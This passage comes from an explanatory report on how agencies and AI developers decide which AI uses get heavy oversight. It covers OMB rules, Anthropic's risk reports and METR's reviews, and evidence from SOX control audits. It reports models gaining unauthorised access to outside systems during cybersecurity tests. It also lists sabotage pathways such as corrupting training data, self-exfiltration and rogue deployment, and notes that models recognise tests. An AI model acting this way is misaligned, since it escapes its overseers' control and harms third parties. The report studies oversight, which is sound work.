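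OMB presumes that 15 categories of use are high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for what the agency does. The categories include controlling the physical movements of robots, diagnosing patients, detecting fraud against government services and deciding whom to hire for federal jobs. Before using high-impact AI, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects, and someone in the agency who did not help develop the AI must review the assessment. The agency must also monitor the AI, train the staff who operate it, provide human oversight, offer appeals and collect feedback. An agency that does not meet these requirements must stop using the AI.

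Agencies have three ways to avoid some or all of them.

| Route | Condition | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Determination | A use in a presumed category does not actually meet the definition | Written reasons to the agency's chief AI officer, and a public summary |
| Pilot | The trial is small and short, and people can opt out where possible | Certification by the chief AI officer, who tracks it centrally |
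| Waiver | Meeting a requirement would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical work | Written risk assessment, yearly renewal, a report to OMB within 30 days and a public summary |

The presumption is sensible because an official who wants lighter treatment for a listed use has to explain why. The weak point in the test for high-impact AI is the phrase "principal basis", because a system that only informs a decision can fall outside it. Yet in the same memorandum, OMB says that risks from AI can arise even when AI "merely informs" a decision or silently fails to act.

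In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, advised agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact. OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* explains that if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and adopts the AI's work, the official's review supplies the justification for the decision. OPM adds that human oversight alone does not exempt a use.

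OPM thought agencies had been too cautious. In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, a blog post about the memo, OPM officials point out that federal hiring takes 87 days on average. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clear guidance but not this part of it. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports Anex-Ries's argument that summaries and recommendations about a candidate will logically have a large influence on who gets the job.

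OPM's argument is sound if the official returns to the applications and forms a separate view. But experiments with people who review agents' work suggest that many officials would not, especially after the first few dozen applications. An official who reads only the AI's summary of each candidate has no independent basis for disagreeing with it. An agency that uses the exemption ought therefore to measure what officials do, for example by checking how often they open the original applications.

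### When organisations classify themselves

Under all these schemes, the organisation that would pay for heavy oversight is also the first to decide whether it applies. The best evidence of how organisations make that decision comes from the lists of AI uses that federal agencies publish each year. These lists cover all kinds of AI, from chatbots to predictive models, so they are better evidence of how organisations classify AI uses than of agents in particular.

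In their 2025 lists, federal agencies reported more than 3,600 AI uses and classed 445 of them, or 12.3%, as high-impact, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). A year earlier, they had put 16.5% in the equivalent categories, under a broader test that included AI that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years. Of these, 175 stayed in the riskier group, 32 moved out of it, and eight moved into it. The 32 included nine that the Department of Justice used in law enforcement. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

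Most classifications therefore survived the change of wording, which suggests that agencies were not simply trying to avoid the high-impact label. But the presumption of high impact proved fairly easy to overcome. Agencies decided that 110 uses in the presumed categories were not high-impact, about one for every four that they accepted as high-impact. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, Valerie Wirtschafter, who carried out the Brookings analysis, calls the "principal basis" definition extremely narrow. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's policy, says it can be very hard to tell whether AI is the principal basis for a decision. Friedler thinks it would be much easier to ask whether AI plays any part in the decision.

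Agencies also seem to apply the test differently. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 215 of the 445 high-impact uses, according to Government Executive (2026). The Department of Health and Human Services had the longest list of uses of any agency but classed a very small share as high-impact. Some of the gap is to be expected because the two departments do different work, and Veterans Affairs runs hospitals, but outsiders cannot tell how much without the reasoning behind each classification.

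Federal agencies had until April 2026 to meet the requirements for high-impact AI or stop using it, which gave them a reason to relabel systems as not high-impact. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes how they responded. Veterans Affairs filled in the required information for 90 systems in use, and either retired four others or returned them to development. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that fell short. The Department of Energy changed the label on two general office assistants from high-impact to not high-impact, which exempted them from the requirements. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system.

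The new labels may well be correct, since an office assistant is seldom the main basis for a decision about anyone's rights. The timing is still a reason for someone outside the department to check them. FedScoop found only one waiver in use, at a national laboratory, for a tool that the Department of Energy had not classed as high-impact. Waivers may be rare because each one lifts only particular requirements and needs renewing every year, while a new label removes all the requirements at once.

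A high-impact label did not guarantee much oversight either. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses operating in 2025 lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Agencies published their lists of these uses before the deadline, and some, such as Veterans Affairs, have since filled gaps.

Some uses were never classified. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the tax authority's list omitted several AI tools that officials said were meant to help build criminal cases. The Small Business Administration, which supports small firms with loans, published no list until March 2026, although the requirement had been in development since 2020. Its officials told GAO they could not determine why, citing missing records and staff turnover.

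The same agency later disagreed with its own inspector general about a pilot project to detect fraud in pandemic loans. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the project was missing from the agency's list. The inspector general believed the project was high-impact, but managers said it was not, even though the model might flag people's loans as fraudulent. Detecting fraudulent use of government services is one of OMB's presumed categories, so the inspector general had the stronger case, unless the model's output had little influence on later decisions. The disagreement was discovered only because someone independent of the project checked. The agency has since agreed to develop a better process for identifying high-impact uses.

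Private employers in New York City had even more freedom to decide whether the rules applied to them. Since July 2023, a city law has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly audit for racial and gender bias and to notify applicants. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion, which the city's rules define narrowly. For example, a tool is covered if the employer gives its score more weight than any other factor. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues report that 155 students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13.

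Those figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used automated tools, and others may have decided that a person's judgement counted for more than the tool's score. Employers did not have to publish or explain that decision, so outsiders could not distinguish those that had made it from those that had ignored the law. An organisation that sorts its own agents will have the same problem unless it records why each deployment got light oversight, including which paths it traced and where they ended.

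## How do leading AI developers trace paths to catastrophe?

The companies that build the most advanced AI models also decide for themselves which of their systems are dangerous. The harms they consider include mass deaths and the loss of human control over AI. They use their own models heavily. In August 2026, Anthropic said its Claude models wrote a "large majority" of the code added to its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). An agent that helps build the next model or its safeguards could do harm that appears only much later.

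Since 2025, Anthropic has published reports that trace such harms back to its models. Its rating of the risk from misaligned models has risen.

| Published | Main models covered | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
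| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, Model 2 | Low |

Anthropic attributed the latest increase to recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

### Which pathways Anthropic lists

In its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic defined the outcome to prevent as "misaligned autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes", which it shortened to sabotage risk. This is broader than the hospital's outcome of a patient dying from the wrong medicine, because an action can count long before it hurts anyone. An agent that spoils a safety experiment doesn't injure anyone immediately, but the company may later release a dangerous model because of the result.

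Anthropic calls a harm path a "pathway". The news site SOFX lists the eight pathways in the February 2026 report on Opus 4.6. The table arranges them by the asset affected.

| Asset | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Safety research | The model does poor work across many projects |
| Critical code | The model sabotages particular programs |
| Later AI models | They contain hidden flaws that help a misaligned AI |
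| Training data | The model corrupts it |
| The model itself | A copy ends up on servers outside the company |
| The company's computers | A copy keeps running there without permission |
| Other AI developers | The model sabotages their work |
| Governments | The model manipulates their decisions |

The first six pathways run through assets inside Anthropic. A company that listed only harms to customers would have missed most of them.

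The list is a product of judgement. Anthropic changed its threat models, which describe how harm could come about, while drafting the pilot report and having it reviewed. In its April 2026 update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic started from the position a model might occupy. For example, if powerful organisations rely on a model to write much of their critical code, a misaligned model could exploit that. This is close to asking which agents can affect a safety claim. But as with the hospital's list, there is no closed set of harms to check this one against.

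Anthropic acknowledges that its threat modelling could miss pathways to catastrophe. Its fuller February report, which covered several kinds of catastrophe, has a heading for "other pathways". The August edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), makes eight claims in its case about misalignment, including that the threat modelling is sufficient. It defends that claim in about two pages of a section of more than sixty, although an omission from the threat modelling would weaken every other claim.

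The August report covers three broad threats: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, AI that automates research, and chemical and biological weapons. In the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticises the absence of cyberattacks from these core threats. The criticism has some merit, because Anthropic cited cybersecurity incidents as its reason for raising the misalignment rating.

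### What evidence Anthropic sets against each pathway

In the pilot report, Anthropic first considered what Opus 4 could do and how it tended to behave, using ability tests, behaviour audits, monitoring data and experience with similar models. It concluded that this evidence was strongly reassuring about pathways that would require the model to work reliably for a long time without anyone noticing, but less reassuring about harm from a single action. It then went through each pathway and stated how much reassurance each kind of evidence provided.

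Long and short pathways differ in the same way as large and small minimal cut sets in engineering. A model that makes frequent mistakes is unlikely to succeed at sabotaging a year of research, but it needs to succeed only once to destroy a file with no backup.

In the August report, Anthropic organised the argument about misalignment into eight claims.

| Claim | Subject | Anthropic's judgement |
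|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strong abilities that the models keep hidden | Unlikely |
| 2 | Expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic knows about | Low |
| 3 | Severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about | Very unlikely |
| 4 | Expected harm from unknown severe misalignment that appears only in some situations | Low |
| 5 | Safeguards against catastrophe from the misalignment in claims 2 and 4 | Likely to work |
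| 6 | Safeguards against catastrophe from the misalignment in claim 3 | Somewhat likely to work |
| 7 | Threat modelling | Sufficient |
| 8 | Misalignment that somebody engineers deliberately | Low risk |

Claims 5 and 6 take safeguards into account, so the overall rating of "low" describes the risk that remains with safeguards in place. An auditor deciding what to examine would set those two claims aside at first. Anthropic has only moderate confidence in its safeguards against a model with bad aims in every situation, so its case for low risk depends heavily on claim 3, that such a model is very unlikely to exist.

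Anthropic supports claim 3 with four lines of evidence: its experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, the way it trained the current models, and its assessment of their behaviour. It judges that each line makes hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that all four together make it "very unlikely". The combined judgement is reasonable if the four lines would fail independently. If one mistaken assumption could undermine them all, they give much less assurance than they seem to, just as the retailer's backups gave less protection than they seemed to because one key opened both the backups and the live database.

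### Which internal deployments get the most attention

Anthropic considers catastrophe less likely to come from customers' use of its models than from its own internal use. It assesses reversible and irreversible harms from internal use separately. It bases its choice of what to monitor most closely on the pathways to harm, including the coding agents that staff use, proposed changes to the company's code, and models in training or under test. The servers that hold the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) have their own security controls.

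A company that lists pathways to catastrophe can still miss deployments that lie on them. In May 2025, Anthropic first released models with software filters meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. For eleven months, until April 2026, the filters did not run on chats with Anthropic's contractors, a gap that the August report disclosed and The Next Web described in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

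The company missed those chats even though they fell under its own list of threats. Someone who started from the outcome, help with a biological weapon, would have asked who could use a capable model without the filters, and the answer would have included contractors. Checking the public products one by one could have shown the filters working in all of them. Mowshowitz also points to a disclosed case in which agents with sensitive access ran without monitoring.

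A search of past records can have the same fault. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed the models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed another group of transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff discovered these in August while preparing material for outside reviewers, and found a fourth incident among them.

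Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, which Claude then reviewed more closely. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. All four came from tests built by one outside partner, and a list of Anthropic's own systems might not include those tests.

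### How other developers draw the line

Google DeepMind and OpenAI put more weight on what a model can do. In the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then works out the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause it. It calls these minimums critical capability levels and tests its models against them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. A hospital or retailer would also need to set a harm threshold, though a far lower one. OpenAI tracks three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself.

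Capability levels are easier to test than pathways, because a company can give every new model the same tests, but they are less useful for deciding which deployments need heavy oversight. A model has the same capabilities whether it is editing a newsletter or maintaining the code that trains its successor, so a company that uses capability levels still has to check what each agent can access.

METR, an outside nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has assessed several developers together. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concentrated on one outcome, a rogue deployment, in which agents run without the company's permission. This focus let METR compare four companies whose own frameworks divide up the risks differently. METR noted that, apart from exceptions marked in the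 report, the companies had removed no other information important to its conclusions.

### What the EU's code asks for

European rules also encourage developers to trace paths to harm. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code's safety chapter applies to the most capable general-purpose models, regardless of their use, whereas the Act's high-risk list classifies systems by purpose.

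The code names four systemic risks that every signatory has to consider:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm
- loss of control over AI
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

For each systemic risk it identifies, a developer must write scenarios of how the harm could come about. The developer decides how many to write and how detailed to make them. It then does risk modelling, which the code defines as "a structured process aimed at specifying pathways" from the model to the harm, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number, a score or a description in words.

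Chin notes that the code uses the term "risk modelling" because "threat modelling" has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. Chin thinks the distinction matters because a threat implies an attacker, and some AI risks have none. A developer that wrote scenarios only about criminals would leave out those in which a model corrupts training data by mistake.

Letting developers choose the scenarios is sensible, because they know more than regulators about what new models can do. But a developer can then satisfy the code with a few scenarios that its safeguards already handle. The code's eighth commitment partly guards against this by requiring a developer to have a person or team assess whether its risk management is adequate and report to the board or an equivalent body.

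### Putting probabilities on the steps

Chin observes that risk modelling puts less emphasis on numbers in AI than in finance. Chin's pathway for biological weapons, for example, runs from a capable model to the release of a biological agent and then to mass deaths, and includes no probabilities. Anthropic's eight claims likewise rely on phrases such as "very unlikely".

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, is one of the best-known attempts to estimate the probability of a path to catastrophe. Carlsmith divides the path to a catastrophe before 2070 into six steps and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier steps have happened.

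| Step | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| People become able to build AI that plans and acts with advanced abilities, at a feasible cost | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making it useful enough to be tempting | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in harmful, high-impact ways | 65% |
| Humanity permanently loses power as a result | 40% |
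| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10%, and reviewers' estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%.

Small disagreements about each step can change the result a lot. If the first five estimates were all ten percentage points lower, the result would be 1.8%, and if they were all ten points higher, it would be 12%. Someone guessing how likely a step is would hardly notice the difference between 40% and 50%. Dividing a story into many steps can also make the total too low. An analyst who uses ten steps and hesitates to put any of them above 90% will get a total below 35%, even if every step is nearly certain.

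A developer can't use estimates like these to determine whether the risk from a particular agent is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. They are more useful for finding the cause of a disagreement. If two people agree on everything except whether making AI safe is much harder than making it useful, they know what to investigate next. A developer can choose which deployments to supervise without an overall risk estimate, as long as it knows which step toward catastrophe each deployment could affect.

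### What METR said about Anthropic's reports

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since the first one. For that pilot report, Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

METR's reviewers have repeatedly accepted Anthropic's conclusion while criticising the evidence. In a March 2026 review of the report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) doubted that Anthropic's assessment of the model's behaviour was sensitive enough. Models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which weakens the results. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected that there might be more.

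The next review, by METR (2026), was harsher. Anthropic had argued in its February report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research, based partly on a survey of how staff used the models. METR considered the survey weak evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's other objection was that Anthropic had considered only full automation, although AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree well before then.

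METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic's rating was probably right, but readers could not have known that from the report.

METR's review of the misalignment section of the August report was more limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the reviewers called it "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

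### The disagreement over research speed

METR's most important criticism concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this, which Cotra (2026) summarises in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The company must observe or expect its models to be improving twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause, rather than more computing power or other resources.

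In the public version of the August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from one of the private report's indicators that research was 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

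METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

METR based its own estimate on 11 weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data. It examined test scores for released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staff, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the increase to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier speed depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 times if the comparison includes other companies'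 models.

The 80% is also in dispute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress depends on researchers' labour and on the computing power available for experiments:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

If AI doubled the effective amount of labour and nothing else changed, progress would be about 1.46 times as fast. It would be twice as fast only if the company also doubled its computing power for experiments. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy that extra computing power, and puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training doesn't explain the acceleration, but that claim doesn't cover computing power for experiments.

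The uncertainty is too large to tell whether the true figure in July was just above or just below two. A safety policy that changes the company's obligations at exactly two is therefore hard to check, and it gives the company a reason to prefer the lower reading. Publishing the range would have been more informative than publishing which side of two the central estimate fell on.

In early November, Anthropic warned in a securities filing for a planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thought the company had already crossed it. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current models, so it did not concede that its July models had already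 crossed the threshold.

### What redaction does to outside checking

Readers can't easily judge between METR and Anthropic because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

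*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the redacted material included an analysis of what might slow the acceleration. METR found no clear bottlenecks, but outsiders can't check its reasoning on the question that matters most for the coming year.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious. If faster AI research is dangerous, publishing a guide to it would increase the danger. But the same information is commercially valuable, so Anthropic would want to keep it secret even if it posed no risk, and outsiders can't tell which motive was behind a particular redaction.

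Financial auditors also see documents that investors never see, but investors can still rely on an audit because auditors follow published standards and a regulator inspects their work. METR's assessment has no equivalent safeguard. According to Brinsa, METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information, and METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, which makes a second opinion more useful.

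Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper for Congress to subpoena the evidence. A less confrontational option would be for a second group of reviewers to examine the same confidential material and publish only whether they reached the same conclusions. Either way, someone besides METR and Anthropic would check the reasoning without giving competitors the details.

### Proposals for internal audit

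People inside the company can also check confidential evidence. Internal auditors are employees or contractors who examine whether an organisation's controls work and report directly to its board. Listed companies, banks and public bodies commonly have them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) considers what internal auditors could do at an AI developer.

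Gomez and colleagues recommend choosing audits by risk, which is close to top-down scoping, rather than visiting each department in turn. The auditors first learn how the company works and identify its main risks. They then list the systems and processes they could audit and propose a plan for the board to approve.

The audits can examine three levels:

| Level | What auditors check | Main drawback |
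|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests of dangerous abilities are sound and filters block harmful answers | Expensive, slows releases, and results go out of date quickly |
| System | Whether access controls, monitoring and incident response work in live use | Requires access to critical infrastructure |
| Governance | Whether the board, safety committees and people who approve releases can stop a dangerous decision | Doesn't examine the technology itself |

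Outside evaluators already provide much of the assurance at the first level. Gomez and colleagues find little evidence that anyone provides similar assurance about the company as a whole, particularly its internal use of models before release. The contractors' chats illustrate this gap. A test of the filters would have shown that they could block a dangerous answer, but a system-level audit could have shown that the filters never ran for one group of users.

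Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a developer that audited once a year could release three models between audits. They suggest different schedules for different controls. A company might check the powers of its safety committee once a year but monitor access to unreleased models continuously.

Internal auditors would also need to see the material Anthropic kept out of METR's public report. Gomez and colleagues describe limiting leaks by giving auditors different levels of access, letting them examine the most sensitive data only in a secure room, and ending their access after a fixed time. They favour a mixed team in which a permanent chief auditor sees the most sensitive information and brings in outside specialists for particular jobs.

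The main doubt about internal auditors is whether they can be independent, since the company pays them and they may find it hard to challenge a powerful founder or delay a release while competitors move ahead. Reporting to the board helps only if the board is willing to act. The public also might not learn what the auditors found. Internal audit could have caught a miscounted survey answer or a missing filter before the reports came out, but outsiders would still depend on reviewers like METR, and on how much the company lets them publish, to judge whether Anthropic's research was less than twice as fast.

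## What does the audit record show that top-down scoping misses?

When a company finds a material error in its published accounts, it restates them, meaning it corrects and reissues them. Researchers can then check whether the company and its auditor reported that its controls were effective in the year of the error. If both did, the control audit probably missed something. Nobody has a comparable record for AI agents, so audits provide some of the best evidence on how often top-down scoping fails.

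### How often companies gave no warning

Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that restated their accounts because of errors linked to weak controls. SOX 404 is the section of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act that requires reports on controls. Only 32.4% of the companies had reported a material weakness while their accounts were wrong, and this share declined over time. The rest had told investors that their controls were effective, and their auditors had agreed.

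Auditors may find more than a third of all material weaknesses, because a company that learns of a weakness can fix it or check the affected figures by hand. That makes it less likely to publish an error and enter the sample. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a material weakness, and auditors find 700 of them. If 10% of those 700 companies later restate, along with half of the other 300, the two groups will produce 70 and 150 restatements. Only 32% of the restating companies will have given a warning, even though auditors found 70% of the weaknesses. The true detection rate could be higher or lower than 70%. Rice and Weber acknowledge that their results may not apply to weaknesses that never lead to a restatement.

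Companies were more likely to stay silent if they were larger, needed to raise money from outside, used one of the biggest audit firms, or paid their auditor more for non-audit services. They were more likely to report a weakness if they were in poor financial health, had reported problems before, had recently changed their auditor or managers, or had an auditor that put in more effort.

### Failing to find a weakness and failing to disclose it

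A company reports a weakness only if one exists, somebody finds it, and managers decide to disclose it, as Chiu and Chou (2018) explain in *Do Both SOX 404 and AS5 Reduce ICFR-Disclosure Errors?* Better scoping can help people find weaknesses, but it can't make managers disclose them.

Rice and Weber's results suggest that some weaknesses go undetected and others are detected but not disclosed. The link with auditors' effort is easiest to explain by detection, since more work should uncover more weaknesses. The link with outside finance looks more like reluctance to disclose, because a company about to sell shares has a strong reason not to alarm investors and is not obviously harder to audit. The effect of size could come from either, because a large company has more places where a weakness could go unnoticed and may also have more influence over its auditor.

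*Why did management and auditors fail to identify ineffective internal controls* (Chan, Lee and Seow, 2008) uses the first year of control audits to compare 56 companies that admitted to material weaknesses only in an amended report with 344 that reported them straight away. The companies that amended their reports tended to be larger, to use a Big Four audit firm (Deloitte, EY, KPMG or PwC) and to spend a larger share of their fees on non-audit services. They also tended to have fewer weaknesses, perhaps because a single fault is easier to overlook than several. These failures happened before the PCAOB adopted a more flexible standard in 2007, so that standard did not cause them.

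Managers may also have been right to think that disclosing weak controls would hurt them. In a later study with Biyu Wu, Rice and Weber followed 659 companies that restated their accounts between late 2004 and 2010. According to the American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*, 134 of them had reported material weaknesses beforehand and 525 had not. Of those 525, 314 later acknowledged that their controls had been weak.

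The companies that had given a warning generally fared worse after restating:

| Consequence | How much more likely for companies that had given a warning |
|---|---|
| SEC enforcement action | About 6% |
| Class-action lawsuit | 5–10% |
| New auditor | 6–9% |
| New chief executive or finance chief | 15–26% |

Rice, Weber and Wu suggest that managers who have reported a weakness cannot plausibly claim later that they didn't know about it. The comparison controls for the size and length of the misstatement and for investors' reaction, but the weaknesses that companies reported early may still have been worse in other ways. An organisation that relies on managers to flag their own dangerous AI agents would create the same incentive not to report if, after an accident, it blamed the managers who had flagged their agents more heavily than those who hadn't.

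### Before and after the 2007 standard

Chiu and Chou's study comes closest to a direct test of the top-down standard. They used 12,627 yearly reports by large US companies from 2002 to 2010 to compare what companies said about their controls under different rules. They treated a restatement as a sign that controls had been weak in the year of the error.

The earliest reports come from before control audits were compulsory, when managers assessed controls without an auditor's opinion. In those reports, 97.6% of the companies whose accounts later proved wrong (568 of 582) had called their controls effective. Once auditors had to give an opinion too, the share fell to 79.0% (1,004 of 1,271). Control audits therefore seem to make missed weaknesses less common, though many remain.

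Chiu and Chou then split the audited reports between the original Auditing Standard No. 2 and its top-down replacement, No. 5.

| Possible error | Under Standard No. 2 | Under Standard No. 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A company that restated had called its controls effective | 512 of 716 (71.5%) | 492 of 555 (88.6%) |
| A company that did not restate had called its controls ineffective | 132 of 3,529 (3.7%) | 72 of 5,105 (1.4%) |

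False alarms became rarer, but missed weaknesses became more common. Chiu and Chou conclude that the new standard made control audits more efficient but inadvertently made the reports less reliable.

The pattern remained after adjusting for company size, profits, debt, industry and several other factors. For restating companies, the regression coefficient for the new standard was 1.413, so the odds of calling controls effective were about 4.1 times as high as before. Chiu and Chou call this a 411% increase, but it is an increase of about 311%. Reading odds as probabilities also exaggerates the change. A 71.5% chance is odds of about 2.5 to 1, and multiplying those by 4.1 gives about 10.3 to 1, or a 91% chance.

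### Whether scoping caused the change

The coefficient for companies that did not restate was 1.418, almost exactly the same as for those that did. After 2007, companies and their auditors became more willing to call controls effective, whether or not the accounts later proved wrong. This looks more like a general reluctance to report weaknesses than a reduced ability to tell good controls from bad. If the top-down approach had directed auditors' attention to the right places, as the PCAOB hoped, restating companies should have become more likely to report a weakness, or at least have changed less than companies that did not restate.

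Chiu and Chou also used poor-quality accruals as a sign of weak controls. Accruals are a company's estimates of income and costs that have not yet turned into cash. The odds of calling controls effective rose about 3.3 times for companies with poor accruals and about 11 times for companies with good ones. This result is more favorable to the new standard, because the change was greater where controls were probably sound.

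Restatements are an imperfect measure in both directions. Some have nothing to do with controls. Chiu and Chou report that over 70% of the restatements in Rice and Weber's data were linked to weak controls, while 6% of the companies said their restatements were not and about 20% gave no explanation. The false alarms are even less certain, because a company can have a material weakness in a year when its accounts happen to be right. Many of the 132 companies in the table may have reported a real weakness before it did any damage.

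The percentages also don't show that restatements became less common. Companies later restated the accounts covered by 716 of 4,245 reports (16.9%) under Standard No. 2, and by 555 of 5,660 (9.8%) under No. 5. Misses therefore fell from 12.1% to 8.7% of all reports. An investor who chose a company at random was less likely to be falsely reassured after 2007, although some errors from the last years of the study may not yet have been found.

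Other things changed around 2007 besides scoping. The new standard made walkthroughs optional and also gave auditors more freedom to use other people's work. Companies had by then had several years to repair their worst controls, and a financial crisis followed soon afterwards. Large companies all changed standards at about the same time, so Chiu and Chou had no comparison group that stayed under the old rules.

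The decline had also started before 2007. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (2017) describes a fall from 2005 to 2009 in adverse opinions, in which auditors declare a company's controls ineffective. Over the same years, auditors gave more clean opinions to companies whose accounts were materially wrong. A standard adopted in 2007 cannot explain the first part of that trend, though it may have prolonged it.

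Other researchers disagree about the effect of the standard. Chiu and Chou cite a 2014 paper by Acito, Hogan and Imdieke, which found that auditors were less likely to identify material weaknesses under No. 5, possibly because they were not testing some risky areas. Chiu and Chou also cite a 2012 paper by Wang and Zhou, which found no evidence that audit quality had fallen. Both findings could be correct, because an auditor who overlooks a weak control may still find any resulting error by checking the accounts directly.

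Events after 2009 suggest that auditors could have found more without a new standard. In 2010, the PCAOB told its inspectors to look harder at control audits. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* finds that firms with more faults in their inspection reports later issued more adverse opinions, including to clients whose accounts were wrong at the time. These firms also charged higher fees, which suggests they did more work. At least some of the earlier misses therefore came from too little effort or reluctance to report problems, rather than from the top-down method itself.

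### What inspectors found in auditors' files

PCAOB inspectors can see what the auditor did, which researchers cannot. In 2010 they examined 309 audits and found that in 46 (15%) the auditor did not have enough evidence for its opinion on controls. Another 50 had less serious faults, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *PCAOB finds common threads in ICFR audit deficiencies* (2012). Accounting Today's *PCAOB Finds Problems with Audits of Internal Controls* adds that 32 of the 46 had more than one fault. Compliance Week reported that the failure rate rose to 22% in the next year's inspections.

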